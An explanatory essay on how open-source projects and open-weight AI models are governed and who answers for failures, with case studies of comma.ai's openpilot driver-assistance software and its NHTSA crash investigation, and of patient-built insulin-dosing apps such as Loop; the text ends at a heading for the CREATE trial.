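# Open-source governance of safety-critical AI and who answers for it

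## How open-source projects are governed, and what changes when the software is AI

Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. Linux, the operating-system kernel that Linus Torvalds began in 1991, is the best-known example, and most commercial software now contains some open-source code. Over the past few years, AI developers have adopted parts of this practice by publishing models for anyone to download, under licences borrowed or adapted from software.

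Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure can directly cause death, injury or serious damage, as with software that steers a car or sets a dose of insulin. Manufacturers of such systems have traditionally kept the design in-house, tested it before sale and answered for it afterwards. Open-source developers publish unfinished work, take changes from strangers, let anyone copy the result and promise nothing about how it will perform. When people build a driving system or a dosing algorithm this way, it is no longer obvious who decides what the software does or who answers for it when it fails.

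### From a proposed change to a release

An open-source project keeps its code in a repository, a store that records every past version and the author of each change. To fix a fault, a contributor copies the repository, edits the code on her own machine and sends the edit back as a proposal. On GitHub, the largest hosting service, developers call the proposal a pull request; Linux developers still email theirs to public mailing lists. Either way, reviewers see which lines the contributor wants to remove or add.

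Automated tests then run on the proposed version, and other developers comment, object or ask for changes. A maintainer decides whether to merge the change, which means accepting it into the official version. Maintainers also have the authority to publish releases. Large projects divide this work among several maintainers. A Linux change usually goes first to the maintainer of one subsystem, such as networking, who collects accepted changes and passes them up to Torvalds.

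Merged code reaches users after a maintainer picks a version, builds installable packages from it, signs them cryptographically so that users can check their origin, and publishes them. Because the build comes after the review, someone who has read the repository may not have read the code she installs. People downstream of the project then modify, host, build on or use the released software. One firm may repackage it for its customers, while another copies it into a vehicle. Each decides separately when to take an update. Even if a maintainer corrects a dangerous fault in an afternoon, a machine running last year's copy will keep the fault until somebody updates it.

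### Who decides

Authority over a project consists of several powers, which different people can hold. People with merge rights decide what the official version contains. The trademark owner decides who may use the project's name, and so which copy the public takes for the real one. Funders pay for reviewers' time. Whoever controls the infrastructure (the repository, the build servers, the signing keys, the download page) controls what users receive and can take the project offline.

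*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how projects distribute these powers, from autocratic leadership to community consensus. In the most autocratic projects, a founder makes the final decision on merges. Torvalds still does this for Linux and also owns the Linux trademark, but the Linux Foundation, a non-profit funded by technology companies, employs him and supports the project's servers. A founder's power in such a project depends largely on whether other developers are willing to keep working with him.

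A company that runs its own project usually owns the name and the servers and lets only its employees merge changes, though outsiders can propose them. Google ran the machine-learning toolkit TensorFlow this way. A committee usually takes over when no company owns the project and the founder has left. When Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, gave up his role as "benevolent dictator for life" in 2018, the core developers replaced him with a five-member steering council that they elect. The council settles disputed changes to the language, while a separate body, the Python Software Foundation, holds the trademark and the money.

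A foundation here means a non-profit that holds a project's assets, such as its trademark and funds, and may set its rules. Competing companies often want one because none of them wants to build products on code that a rival controls. Meta handed PyTorch, its toolkit for training neural networks, to the Linux Foundation in 2022. A board with representatives appointed by member companies took over the budget and business decisions, while the maintainers kept the technical decisions. Foundations can keep a project going after its original sponsor loses interest. They usually do not write the code or certify that it is safe, although European law now gives some of them a limited legal role as "stewards".

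### Forks, and what a maintainer cannot prevent

None of these authorities can stop users from leaving for a fork, a separately developed copy of the project that the original maintainers don't control. Anyone can start one without permission, because the licence already lets them change and share the code. A maintainer who ignores complaints, or a company that wants to start charging for software it gave away, has to consider that users may move to a fork.

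OpenRadioss is a program for simulating crashes, impacts and blasts, used by carmakers and military contractors. The engineering firm Altair made its code open source in 2022 and kept developing it mostly in-house. Siemens, which bought Altair in 2025, replaced the program with a proprietary version and took the public code off GitHub before announcing the change, according to FOSS Force's *Rocky Linux Rescues OpenRadioss From Siemens' Dumpster* (2026). The day the news broke in October 2026, Brian Clemens of the Rocky Enterprise Software Foundation announced a fork named OpenCourant, under the same licence.

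Getting a fork of OpenRadioss to work was harder than securing the legal right to make one. The program relied on a proprietary library to read its input files. That library had never been in the public repository's version history, and it disappeared when the repositories went down. The newest copies the OpenCourant team could find were months too old for the rest of the code. Then a community member produced an archived original, which the team checked against an independently recovered copy of the same build. FOSS Force reports that within about a week the fork was shipping for all three of the old platforms, though one function was still missing and the team was appealing for former maintainers. A carmaker that relies on crash simulations would also want evidence that the fork computes the same results as the program it replaces, and a licence does not provide that evidence.

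Forks limit the control that even careful maintainers have over their code. Asahi Linux, a project that brings Linux to Apple's newer Macs, refuses code generated by AI tools. It's FOSS's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* recounts that developers who disagreed with the policy split off as Gravity Linux. Asahi has since announced that it is giving up the permissive MIT licence, under which others had taken its unfinished code without credit, for the GNU General Public License. The new licence obliges anyone who distributes a modified version to offer the source code on the same terms, but a fork that meets its conditions remains lawful. The maintainers of a safety-critical project can likewise reject a modification they consider dangerous and refuse it the use of their name, but somebody else can still ship it.

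### "As is"

Nearly every open-source licence contains a warranty disclaimer, a clause in which authors supply the software "as is" and decline liability for its effects. The last of the MIT licence's three short paragraphs contains only this disclaimer. The arrangement is reasonable for volunteers, who could hardly insure against every use of code they give away without knowing who will use it or for what.

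Despite the disclaimer, someone may still be responsible under contract, regulation or tort law. A hospital or carmaker can buy a supported version from a vendor, who contracts to provide corrections for a fee and may accept some liability. Regulation can place duties on the firm that puts a finished device on the market, whatever licence its components carry. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, lets an injured person sue someone whose carelessness caused the injury. A pedestrian hit by a car never accepted the licence of its software, so the disclaimer may not bind her at all. Some legal systems also limit a disclaimer's force between parties who did accept it. In the United Kingdom, a business cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its own negligence.

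To win her claim, the pedestrian must find a defendant, show that he owed her a duty of care, and trace her injury to something he did. If volunteers wrote the code and the driver installed it himself, there may be no vendor or manufacturer to sue, and the driver may be the only defendant she can find.

### Open weights and open-source AI

AI changes what an open-source project has to publish. A programmer can follow another programmer's source code line by line, but a model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the numerical parameters, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model performs well. Michael Dolan, who heads legal programmes at the Linux Foundation, said in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that a weights file looks like "a stream of data with a bunch of commas in it". A reviewer couldn't make sense of a change to such a file by reading it. She would have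 to test how the model behaves, or examine the data and code used to produce it, if the developer has published them.

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, whether or not its training data and code are public. Often the developer has not published them. People who have the weights can run the model, test it for faults and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new material. With the weights alone, they cannot rebuild the model from scratch or trace a fault back to the training documents that caused it.

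The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, set a standard for AI in late 2024 with its Open Source AI Definition. To qualify, a developer must release the weights and code on open-source terms, along with either the training data or sufficiently detailed information about it. Allowing information in place of the data was a compromise, since the drafters had first pushed for the data itself. Dolan defends the compromise on practical grounds, arguing that developers often have no right to share their training data and that almost no AI would qualify as open under a stricter rule. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that there are still strong arguments for treating training data as the AI equivalent of source code. His point is strong for safety work, because an auditor can learn from a good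 description what sort of material went into a model, but can't use the description to retrain the model and see whether a fault goes away.

On 29 May 2026, after three months of work with the Open Source Initiative, the G7's digital and technology ministers approved a non-binding *Vision on AI openness opportunities and shared language*. They treat openness as a spectrum and ask anyone who describes an AI model as "open" to state which components are available and on what terms. Their four tiers of openness depend on five elements: weights, deployment code (the code needed to run the model), training code, training data and restrictions on use.

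| Tier | Licence | Weights and deployment code | Training code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Open-source | Yes | Yes | Yes, in full |
| Open Source AI | Open-source | Yes | Yes | Yes, or detailed information where sharing is legally or technically impossible |
| Open Weights AI | Open-source | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| Weights Available AI | Restricts use, for instance by purpose or country | Yes | Not required | Not required |

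The term "open-weight model" covers all four tiers. The scheme is coarse by design; RedMonk, a firm of industry analysts, contrasts it with the Linux Foundation's earlier Model Openness Framework, which grades 17 components. Stephen O'Grady of RedMonk surveyed 68 models in May 2026 and, as TechTarget reports, classed 40 of them as something other than closed. Of those, 20 were in the third tier, 20 in the fourth and none in the upper two. More fully documented models exist, such as OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, so the count describes O'Grady's sample and not the whole field. Still, anyone who hears a commercial model called "open" would be wise to assume that they can get the weights and little else.

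Tiers describe what a developer has published, and a licence sets out what others may do with it. Software licences suit models poorly because they were built around copyright, which may not protect model weights at all. On 28 May 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) released version 1.1 of OpenMDW (Open Model, Data and Weights), a licence written for models, and Nvidia announced that it would adopt it for several model families. The short licence grants permission under copyright, patent, database and trade-secret law for everything in the package. Anyone who passes the material on must include the licence and the notices of origin. The licence places no conditions on the model's outputs. A user who sues claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright loses the permission, unless the suit responds to one that the other side brought first.

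Fontana expects some resistance to the copyright half of that clause because many programmers believe that AI companies misused their code as training data. He also sees no compelling reason to prefer OpenMDW to an established software licence. Dolan submitted OpenMDW to the Open Source Initiative for review in August (Dolan, 2026, *For Approval*). A participant in the discussion explained that reviewers test a licence for AI against both the software definition and the AI definition. Fontana replied to that message on 28 August, when the debate was still open (Fontana, 2026, *For Approval*). OpenMDW does not require publishers to release any particular component, so a model released under it can still fall in the G7's third tier.

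Open AI models carry the same kind of warranty disclaimer as open-source software. Under OpenMDW, providers supply everything "as is", exclude warranties "to the greatest extent permissible under applicable law" and decline liability for any claim. The recipient alone is responsible for investigating what they receive. Some recipients work on machines that can injure people. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026) counts 48 groups of releases from 12 groups of publishers by the end of August, in fields that include autonomous driving and medical and surgical AI. The count comes from the licence's promoters, but anyone can check it against the public licence texts. A firm that builds a surgical product on such a model gets no promise from the developer under the licence that the model works.

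### Open release and open governance

Open governance means that outsiders can join in decisions about a project under published rules. A developer can publish everything and still make every decision alone. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains the distinction using terms from Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics for her studies of shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. An open-access resource is one that anybody may take from and nobody manages, while a commons is run by a defined community under its own rules. Ostrom found eight features that lasting commons tend to share, including monitoring, graduated penalties and inexpensive ways to settle disputes. Garrido-Merchán thinks the feature that most sharply separates a commons from a firm or a regulator is that most of the people affected by the rules can take part in changing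 them. By that standard, model weights that are available to download but have no such rules are an open-access resource rather than a commons.

Developers train most open models privately, then release them. To learn what collaboration happens around that pattern, Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects. They began their search on Hugging Face Hub, the main site for sharing models, and looked for text-generating models that others had adapted more than 100 times. They took the 250 most downloaded entries, sorted the publishers by type and picked a deliberately varied set, from the Chinese company Ant Group to the National Library of Norway and Masakhane, a grassroots initiative for African languages.

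They found that collaboration takes place over six kinds of thing (models, data, software, evaluation, computing power and community), and a project can be open in one and closed in another. Governance ranged from centralised company control to loose grassroots networks, and most projects had some formal structure. A small, selected group does the early work, and participation widens after release, when outsiders fine-tune the model, test it and report faults. This timing is awkward for safety because developers choose the training data and train out harmful behaviour before release, when outsiders usually have the least say.

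Seventeen interviews can show the range of arrangements but not how common each one is, and the evidence is developers' own accounts of projects that the researchers picked partly for being collaborative. One of the four authors works at Hugging Face, which hosts the models and coordinated one of the projects. Larger quantitative studies that the paper reviews found that one per cent of the models on the Hugging Face Hub account for 99 per cent of downloads, and that developers tend to gather around a new model and then leave for the next. Those who stay mostly ask for documentation and support and seldom contribute improvements. A software project usually has a few people who know its code from years of work on it, but an older model may have nobody with that knowledge when someone finds a fault.

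The fullest attempt to build a language model collectively was BLOOM, which the BigScience Workshop released in 2022. More than 1,000 people from 66 nations and 250 organisations contributed. Hugging Face coordinated them, and the French government subsidised their time on the Jean Zay supercomputer. Outsiders took part from the start and helped assemble the training data. But BLOOM's licence forbids certain harmful uses, which puts it in the bottom tier of the G7's scale. The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained by itself and released in August 2025 under the unrestrictive Apache 2.0 licence, rank higher.

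Wide participation did not make anyone answerable for BLOOM either. The organisers ran BigScience as a research workshop and did not incorporate it, so there was no legal entity that a court could order to correct the model or pay for its errors.

### Many hands

Accountability means that an identifiable party has a duty to explain what a system did, correct it and bear the consequences. Publishing code does not create that duty, though it can make the explanation much easier to check. Contestability is the practical ability of affected people or outsiders to challenge a system's design or decisions and get a response. A critic who has the code can point to the faulty line, but getting a response still depends on whoever runs the project.

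In several regulated industries, such as rail and nuclear power, the party responsible for a system must write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The writer breaks a main claim (this braking system will stop the train within a given distance) into narrower claims and supports each with tests, analysis or operating records. Open-source developers rarely know the specific use their software will be put to, so writing the safety case tends to fall to the deployer, the person or organisation that puts the system to use. The deployer did not write the software and may not control the next version. Each update can also undermine the evidence, because the existing tests were done on an earlier version.

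When so many people contribute to a system, it can cause obvious harm even though no one person's share seems large enough to blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a workshop with GitHub in April 2024, includes an example. Someone uses an open model to make a sexual image of a real person without her consent. The model's developer could have screened the training data. Whoever fine-tuned the model could have added a filter, the hosting site could have removed versions tailored to making such images, and the maker of the app could have built in detection and a way to report abuse. Each of them can say, with some truth, that the others were better placed to act.

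Partnership on AI warns that responsibility can be left unassigned in such a chain. It also notes that a company that keeps its model closed often does all of these jobs itself, which makes it easier to know whom to hold to account but gives outsiders less to inspect and the company more control. These are views from a workshop, not measured results. Which arrangement serves an injured person better depends on the particular system, and five questions help to determine this.

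1. Who can change the system? Merge rights answer this for the official version, but a fork has its own maintainers, and a deployer may have made changes that nobody else has seen.
2. Who can stop a deployed copy? Withdrawing a release does nothing to a copy that is already running on somebody's machine.
3. Who can be identified after harm? An investigator needs a name and an address, and a username may lead to neither.
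4. Who must report the fault and correct it? Many maintainers do both out of conscience; the question is whether law or contract obliges anyone to.
5. Who pays: the authors, the deployer, an insurer, or the injured person?

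## openpilot: open-source driver assistance

openpilot is driver-assistance software that people add to cars they already own. The company comma.ai, which George Hotz founded in 2015, leads its development and publishes the code. Hotz was already known for unlocking the iPhone and hacking the PlayStation 3. A buyer fixes the company's $999 camera device to the windscreen and plugs it into the car's wiring. The software then steers within the lane and, on many models, accelerates and brakes. The driver has to watch the road throughout and be ready to take over, an arrangement that engineers call Level 2 automation. On its home page, *make driving chill*, comma.ai claimed in late October 2026 that more than 30,000 cars carried its devices and that users had driven 414.6 million miles. It lists over 350 compatible models from 27 brands.

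### The comma one

Hotz first planned to sell a finished product. In September 2016 he presented the comma one, a $999 device with a $24 monthly subscription that would replace the rear-view mirror in certain Hondas and Acuras. On 20 October he argued on the company's blog that it only improved on the lane keeping and cruise control that Honda already offered. The Eno Center for Transportation quotes his conclusion that it "should be legal everywhere the Honda systems are" in *Autonomous Vehicle Company Shuts Down in Fear of Regulation*.

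A week later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, sent him a letter and a special order, which is a binding demand for information. *The delicate balance between brilliance, safety and arrogance* (Tobe, 2016) reprints the central passage. NHTSA classed the comma one as "replacement motor vehicle equipment" and comma.ai as a manufacturer under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act. That law requires manufacturers to keep their products free of defects that pose an unreasonable risk to safety, and to recall products that have such defects. The agency's top lawyer also doubted that telling drivers to pay attention would be enough. According to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Scared This Self-Driving Entrepreneur Off the Road*, he saw a "high likelihood" that some drivers would use the device beyond its intended purpose.

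Tatarevic goes through NHTSA's whole order in *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel*. The agency asked how owners would install and use the device, which cars it supported, and what it would do in a car it did not support. It also asked which roads, speeds, traffic and weather comma.ai believed the device could handle safely, and what testing supported that belief. Other questions dealt with side effects on the rest of the car, federal vehicle standards, the missing mirror and the dates of sale. Hotz had to answer under oath by 10 November or risk fines of up to $21,000 a day. NHTSA urged him to delay the launch until he could ensure the product was safe, citing the risk to his customers and to "other road users".

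Hotz cancelled the comma one on Twitter the next day, writing that he would rather build technology than deal with "regulators and lawyers". NHTSA had warned that it could prohibit the sale if it found the device defective, according to Fortune's *This Self-Driving Car Startup Just Shelved Its Device* (2016), but the agency had not banned it. An agency spokesman told Transport Topics that the decision to cancel was Hotz's own.

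Tatarevic thought the company could have answered everything in a day. Robohub sided with comma.ai, arguing that a tiny firm with a machine-learning system could not do the testing that a large carmaker can, and that such letters would discourage the industry. Hotz complained that NHTSA wanted a user manual under oath before he had taken any pre-orders. Some of the questions were easy, since a company weeks from launch should have installation instructions. It is much harder to show that a learned driving system is safe at a given speed in given weather, which is probably what other drivers on the road would care about most.

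### Giving the code away

On 30 November 2016, comma.ai put its driving code on GitHub under the MIT licence and named it openpilot. It also published plans for the Neo, a device that hobbyists could build from a OnePlus 3 phone, a circuit board that connects to the car's internal network, and a 3D-printed case. Hotz estimated that the parts cost about $700. The company had redesigned some of them to make assembly easier, as Fortune (2016) reported, and was encouraging people to build their own.

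Hotz reasoned that NHTSA could recall only a product that somebody sells, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why Ex-Hacker George Hotz is Giving Away Self-Driving Software*. He argued that publishing plans was "a whole lot more like free speech" (quoted in Webber, 2016, *American start-up Comma.ai releases open-source autonomous driving kit*). But VentureBeat reported that he promised to warn the agency before selling anything.

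The argument had some basis in the statute. The Safety Act defines a manufacturer as someone "manufacturing or assembling" vehicles or equipment, or importing them for resale. A reader quoted this wording in a comment on The Truth About Cars' *Hotz Cancels Comma One Autonomous Driving Device After NHTSA Information Request* (2016). With the Neo, comma.ai supplied instructions, and hobbyists assembled the device for their own cars, not for sale. Much the same driving system could therefore reach the road without an obvious company for NHTSA to question. But software might count as equipment even when it is free. In an enforcement bulletin that September, NHTSA (2016) had put off explaining how it decides which devices are motor vehicle equipment, and neither the agency nor a court appears to have settled whether free driving code qualifies.

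comma.ai later returned to selling hardware but kept the software separate. A new owner sets up the device by telling it where to download its software, and the project's own introduction, *openpilot*, explains that this can be custom software. Formally, then, the company sells a small computer with cameras, and the owner chooses what will drive the car. That separation has not kept NHTSA away. When the agency opened a defect investigation in September 2026, it named three generations of comma.ai's hardware and openpilot as well. The company also files crash reports under a standing order in which NHTSA requires makers of vehicles and equipment to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems. A volunteer who publishes a modified version and sells no hardware is in a far less certain position.

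### From the camera to the steering wheel

openpilot passes camera images through a neural network that its developers trained on recorded driving. The network predicts where the car should go and what is in front of it. Control code turns the prediction into commands for the steering, accelerator and brakes, and sends them over the internal network that the car's electronic parts already use. How much openpilot controls depends on the car. On some models it only steers, while the manufacturer's own cruise control keeps the distance and brakes, as reporters explain in 凤凰网's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), a Chinese article about the company.

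Separate safety code checks commands before they reach the car. This code runs on its own microcontroller and contains no neural network. It blocks commands that exceed fixed limits, and it disengages openpilot when the driver presses the brake pedal or the cancel button. comma.ai's documentation page *Safety* requires that the driver always be able to retake control immediately and that the car not change its path too quickly for the driver to react. The software also monitors the driver through a camera and sounds an alert when it detects distraction. The company describes an alert driver as "necessary, but not sufficient" for safe use.

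This separation makes the public code more useful to outsiders, because a competent programmer can read the safety code and check its limits, which nobody can do with the network's weights. comma.ai follows strict coding rules for that part, similar to those carmakers use to keep error-prone constructions out of their programs. It also runs tests in simulation, on bench hardware and in cars before each release. By its own assessment, the company observes guidelines from ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems. It offers no warranty and, unlike some suppliers of vehicle operating systems, names no outside company that has certified a fixed version.

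### What the steering limit allows

comma.ai publishes one limit in a form that anyone can work through: at maximum actuation, the car needs 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways. Suppose, for simplicity, that the sideways acceleration *a* is constant. The distance *d* covered in time *t* is then *d* = ½*at*², which gives

*a* = 2*d*/*t*² = 2 × 1 / 0.9² ≈ 2.5 metres per second squared,

or about a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. A typical American motorway lane is 3.7 metres wide. A car 1.8 metres wide, driving in the middle, has a little under a metre to spare on each side. So if openpilot suddenly steered as hard as the limit permits, the car would reach the edge of its lane in roughly 0.9 seconds, having travelled 27 metres forward at 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour).

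If a driver corrects the fault after half a second, the car has drifted about 0.3 metres. After a second and a half, it has drifted 2.8 metres, most of the way into the next lane, and is moving sideways at 3.7 metres per second. A real steering fault would build up less abruptly than this calculation assumes. Hotz told IEEE Spectrum that a driver could overcome a faulty turn of the wheel with a little finger. But the driver needs a hand near the wheel to do this quickly, and comma.ai's slogan is "hands free driving for the car you already have".

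The limit also protects only against commands that are too strong. When the network misses a stopped car, openpilot sends no brake command, so the safety code has nothing to block. Limits on braking may even make a late response less effective. In 2016 Hotz gave the maximum as 0.3 g, or three-tenths of the acceleration due to gravity. At that rate, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 150 metres to stop, compared with less than 60 in a hard stop on a dry road. Gentle braking reduces the risk of being hit from behind when the system brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, but it means the driver must handle emergencies.

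### Rules for forks

Forks of openpilot such as FrogPilot and sunnypilot have their own users. comma.ai sets these conditions for forks in *Safety*:

- Developers must not disable or weaken driver monitoring.
- They must not disable or weaken the checks on excessive actuation.
- If they change any of the code in the safety directory, they may not use the openpilot trademark. They must also keep the full safety test suite and pass every test in it, including new tests that cover their changes.

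comma.ai bans developers who break these rules from its servers, along with their users. A fork that alters the safety code loses the name even if it passes every test.

The MIT licence includes none of these conditions, so a developer who ignores them can still distribute the code under another name. The server ban cuts off comma.ai's online services, but the driving software runs on the device in the car, so a banned car can still steer itself. The ban might also leave comma.ai knowing less about the cars it has most reason to worry about, because their data would no longer reach its servers. The tests are valuable to conscientious developers, but any developer can delete them, and nobody has to see the results before a driver installs the fork.

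A fork of openpilot that follows every rule may still drive worse than the original. The rules protect driver monitoring and the limits on actuation, but developers can replace the driving model or change how the software follows traffic. Their version could pass all the safety tests but detect a stationary car later than openpilot does.

comma.ai has one means of control that most open-source projects lack, because it sells the device. It could try to make the hardware refuse any software that the company has not signed. It has chosen to let owners install what they like.

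### Five crashes

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of openpilot (PE26007) on 21 September 2026. The investigation covers an estimated 30,000 devices and five crashes in which cars hit stopped or slow-moving vehicles in their own lane. Two of the crashes killed three people, and four injured 11. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that investigators learned of the crashes through company crash reports, a consumer complaint and inquiries to police. They have confirmed that the comma.ai system was on or engaged in "multiple crashes", and suspect openpilot may not have adequately detected or responded to the vehicles ahead. They also quote the company's promises of hands-free driving and software that can drive "for hours without intervention".

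These are early findings. 凤凰网's reporters point out that a device can have power without openpilot controlling the car. NHTSA intends to verify the system's status in each incident and evaluate the safeguards, according to TechRadar's *The NHTSA investigates Comma's self-driving kit after a string of crashes*. None of the ten investigations NHTSA opened between 23 October and 19 November 2026 concerns comma.ai, so the agency did not advance the case to a later stage in those weeks.

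In one of the fatal crashes, in Ascension Parish, Louisiana, in February 2026, a 2022 Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its emergency lights on, and two passengers in the Toyota's back seat died. comma.ai reported that the device appeared to be running third-party software, which Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026) identifies as FrogPilot. NHTSA believes that modified versions may have played a part in other crashes. Investigators therefore have to establish which code each car was running and whether the fork had changed anything relevant. If FrogPilot used comma.ai's driving model unaltered, the fault could lie in the original. comma.ai has warned that its cruise control may respond poorly to stationary vehicles in the lane. Neither the company nor Hotz, who left its daily management in 2022 but remains one of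 its main owners, answered reporters' questions.

The record is not enough to calculate a reliable crash rate. Three deaths in 414.6 million miles would be about 0.7 per 100 million, lower than the US average of a little over one. But the mileage is comma.ai's own count and includes driving with openpilot switched off; in 2025 the company said openpilot was engaged for 56 per cent of the miles. The three deaths are only those NHTSA has linked to the devices so far. Assisted driving is also mostly on motorways, which have fewer deaths per mile than other roads.

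No independent assessment of openpilot's safety on public roads appears to exist from 2025 or 2026. The best-known outside test dates from 2020, when Consumer Reports ranked comma.ai's kit above Tesla's Autopilot and Cadillac's Super Cruise (Stumpf, 2020, *Consumer Reports Ranks This Aftermarket Driver Assistance Kit Above Tesla Autopilot*). Both the hardware and the driving model have changed since then. Academic researchers do use the public code. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) describes tests of openpilot in a driving simulator with misleading lane scenes, and *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) deals with patterns designed to fool its camera. Such studies can expose weaknesses, but they can't show how often people using openpilot crash.

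Closed systems also have poor records, and a manufacturer with full control of its software may still not know what happened on the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, examined two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. It criticised Ford's implementation, the limits of driver monitoring and the lack of federal rules on recording data. NTSB (2026) also found federal oversight of such systems insufficient. Ford learned of one crash from a social media post two weeks afterwards and of the other from investigators a month later, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.

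### Who takes the risk

comma.ai's case for openness is partly commercial. Hotz wanted openpilot to be to Tesla what Android is to Apple's iOS, with free software bringing users into the company's network. In *The Android of Self Driving Cars* (2016) comma.ai also described its aim as giving everyone a platform to build on and fitting better driver assistance to existing cars. Hotz expected outsiders to add support for vehicles that his small team would never get to. They did: openpilot began with two Honda and Acura models, and more than 700 people had contributed to it by 2025. Drivers get features that they might otherwise have to buy a new car to obtain, and anyone can examine the safety code, which few carmakers allow.

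Critics have objected from the start that openpilot puts other people at risk too. Fortune (2017) described Hotz as turning public roads into "his own personal laboratory". TechRadar's reviewer felt "very uneasy" that strangers on the internet were writing software to control his car, although he later drove more than 1,000 miles with it and cancelled his Ford subscription. The objection is stronger for forks, which are modified versions of openpilot. In September 2026 a Tesla owner posted a video of his car driving itself with one fork, sunnypilot, and the writer Cairo Smith replied that people should not be free to run whatever software they want on a self-driving car. Farahani, an Iranian journalist who relays the exchange from the website Futurism, adds that modified versions lack the clear accountability of a large company's system.

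A driver who installs openpilot can read the warnings and the warranty disclaimer. The passengers in Louisiana may have known nothing about the software, and the drivers around them had no say in its use. Supporters can fairly answer that other road users have no say over BlueCruise either, but when one company controls every copy, a regulator can hold that company responsible for carrying out a recall. Waymo, which operates its own driverless taxis, updated all its affected vehicles in November 2025 after some had passed stopped school buses. The update was not enough, since most of the incidents that NHTSA identified came after it. The agency has opened a new inquiry into the recall, and it still knows which company must fix the problem.

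If NHTSA found a defect in openpilot, comma.ai could offer owners a corrected version, but a car running FrogPilot, a fork of openpilot, would stay faulty until FrogPilot's maintainers adopted the correction. comma.ai could reduce that risk by locking its devices to approved software, but this would shut out many of the developers who made openpilot work on so many cars.

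## Open-source insulin dosing: from patients' code to a cleared medical product

Since the mid-2010s, people with type 1 diabetes have written and shared software that doses their insulin. The main systems, OpenAPS, AndroidAPS and Loop, are automated control algorithms that work mostly by formulas a programmer can read. They use little or no machine learning, so they are not AI in the sense that openpilot's neural network is. But they provide randomised evidence on how open-source software performs when its decisions can kill, and open-source AI mostly lacks such evidence.

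In type 1 diabetes the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up sugar from the blood, so patients have to supply it themselves. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood sugar, which can lead to seizures, coma and death. Too little for too long can lead to ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood that can also be fatal. The right dose changes with meals, exercise and illness.

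### How the software chooses a dose

The patient wears a continuous glucose monitor, which estimates her blood sugar, and an insulin pump, which delivers insulin through a thin tube under the skin. The pump gives a slow background supply, called basal insulin, and larger single doses, called boluses, for meals or high readings. The software connects the two devices.

Innolitics, a medical-device software consultancy, reproduces the regulatory summary of Tidepool Loop, a version of Loop that US regulators later cleared. The app takes a glucose reading every five minutes. It then uses recent readings, insulin already given, and the food and exercise the user has entered to forecast her glucose up to six hours ahead, about as long as rapid-acting insulin keeps working. It compares the forecast with her target range and calculates how much insulin would bring her into that range. Her settings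 include a maximum basal rate and a maximum bolus. If the current reading or any forecast value is below her "glucose safety limit", the app suspends insulin. Otherwise it can send the pump a new basal rate. It can also recommend a bolus to correct high glucose, but she has to confirm the bolus.

The numbers below are invented and simplified to illustrate one such decision, and they are not medical guidance. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 50 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Her normal basal rate is 1.0 unit an hour, her maximum is 2.5, her safety limit is 75 mg/dL and her target is 105. The sensor reads 180, and the app forecasts a steady fall to 155. No value is below 75, so the app may add insulin:

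correction = (155 − 105) / 50 = 1.0 unit.

The pump would have to run at 3.0 units an hour to deliver that unit over half an hour. The maximum rate is 2.5 units an hour, so the pump delivers about 0.21 units over the next five minutes. Then the app takes a new reading and repeats the calculation.

Suppose the sensor reads 60 mg/dL too high throughout. The patient's real glucose is 120 and heading for 95, and the extra unit would lower it to 45, below the 54 at which doctors consider hypoglycaemia serious. The maximum rate only slows the fall, because the pump takes 40 minutes instead of 30 to deliver the unit. The safety limit doesn't help either, because the app checks it against the same false readings. openpilot's steering limits have a similar weakness when its network fails to detect a stopped car.

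### From a conference slogan to a working app

MedTech Dive traces the movement to a 2013 meeting at Stanford University, where patients, relatives and developers coined the slogan #WeAreNotWaiting. No system that adjusted insulin automatically was on sale yet. Patients and parents had begun finding ways to get glucose readings onto their phones, and one father built a device that linked his daughter's pump to an iPhone. The software engineer Nate Racklyeft then developed Loop, an iPhone app. Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and her collaborators published OpenAPS in 2015. AndroidAPS runs the OpenAPS dosing algorithm on an Android phone.

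Users download Loop's code, build the app themselves and connect it to their own devices. Anna McCollister, a consultant who has type 1 diabetes, told MedTech Dive that she trusted Loop's algorithms and error reporting more than those of other systems. Nearly everyone she knew in the project was a patient or a patient's parent or spouse, so they had a personal reason to fix faults quickly.

Early studies mostly followed people who had already chosen to use the software. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) tracked 558 new users aged 1 to 71 for six months. The share of time their glucose was in the usual target range, 70 to 180 mg/dL, rose from 67 to 73 per cent. The study had no comparison group, so nobody could tell how much of the gain came from Loop and how much from the extra attention that motivated people were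 paying to their diabetes.

### The CREATE trial

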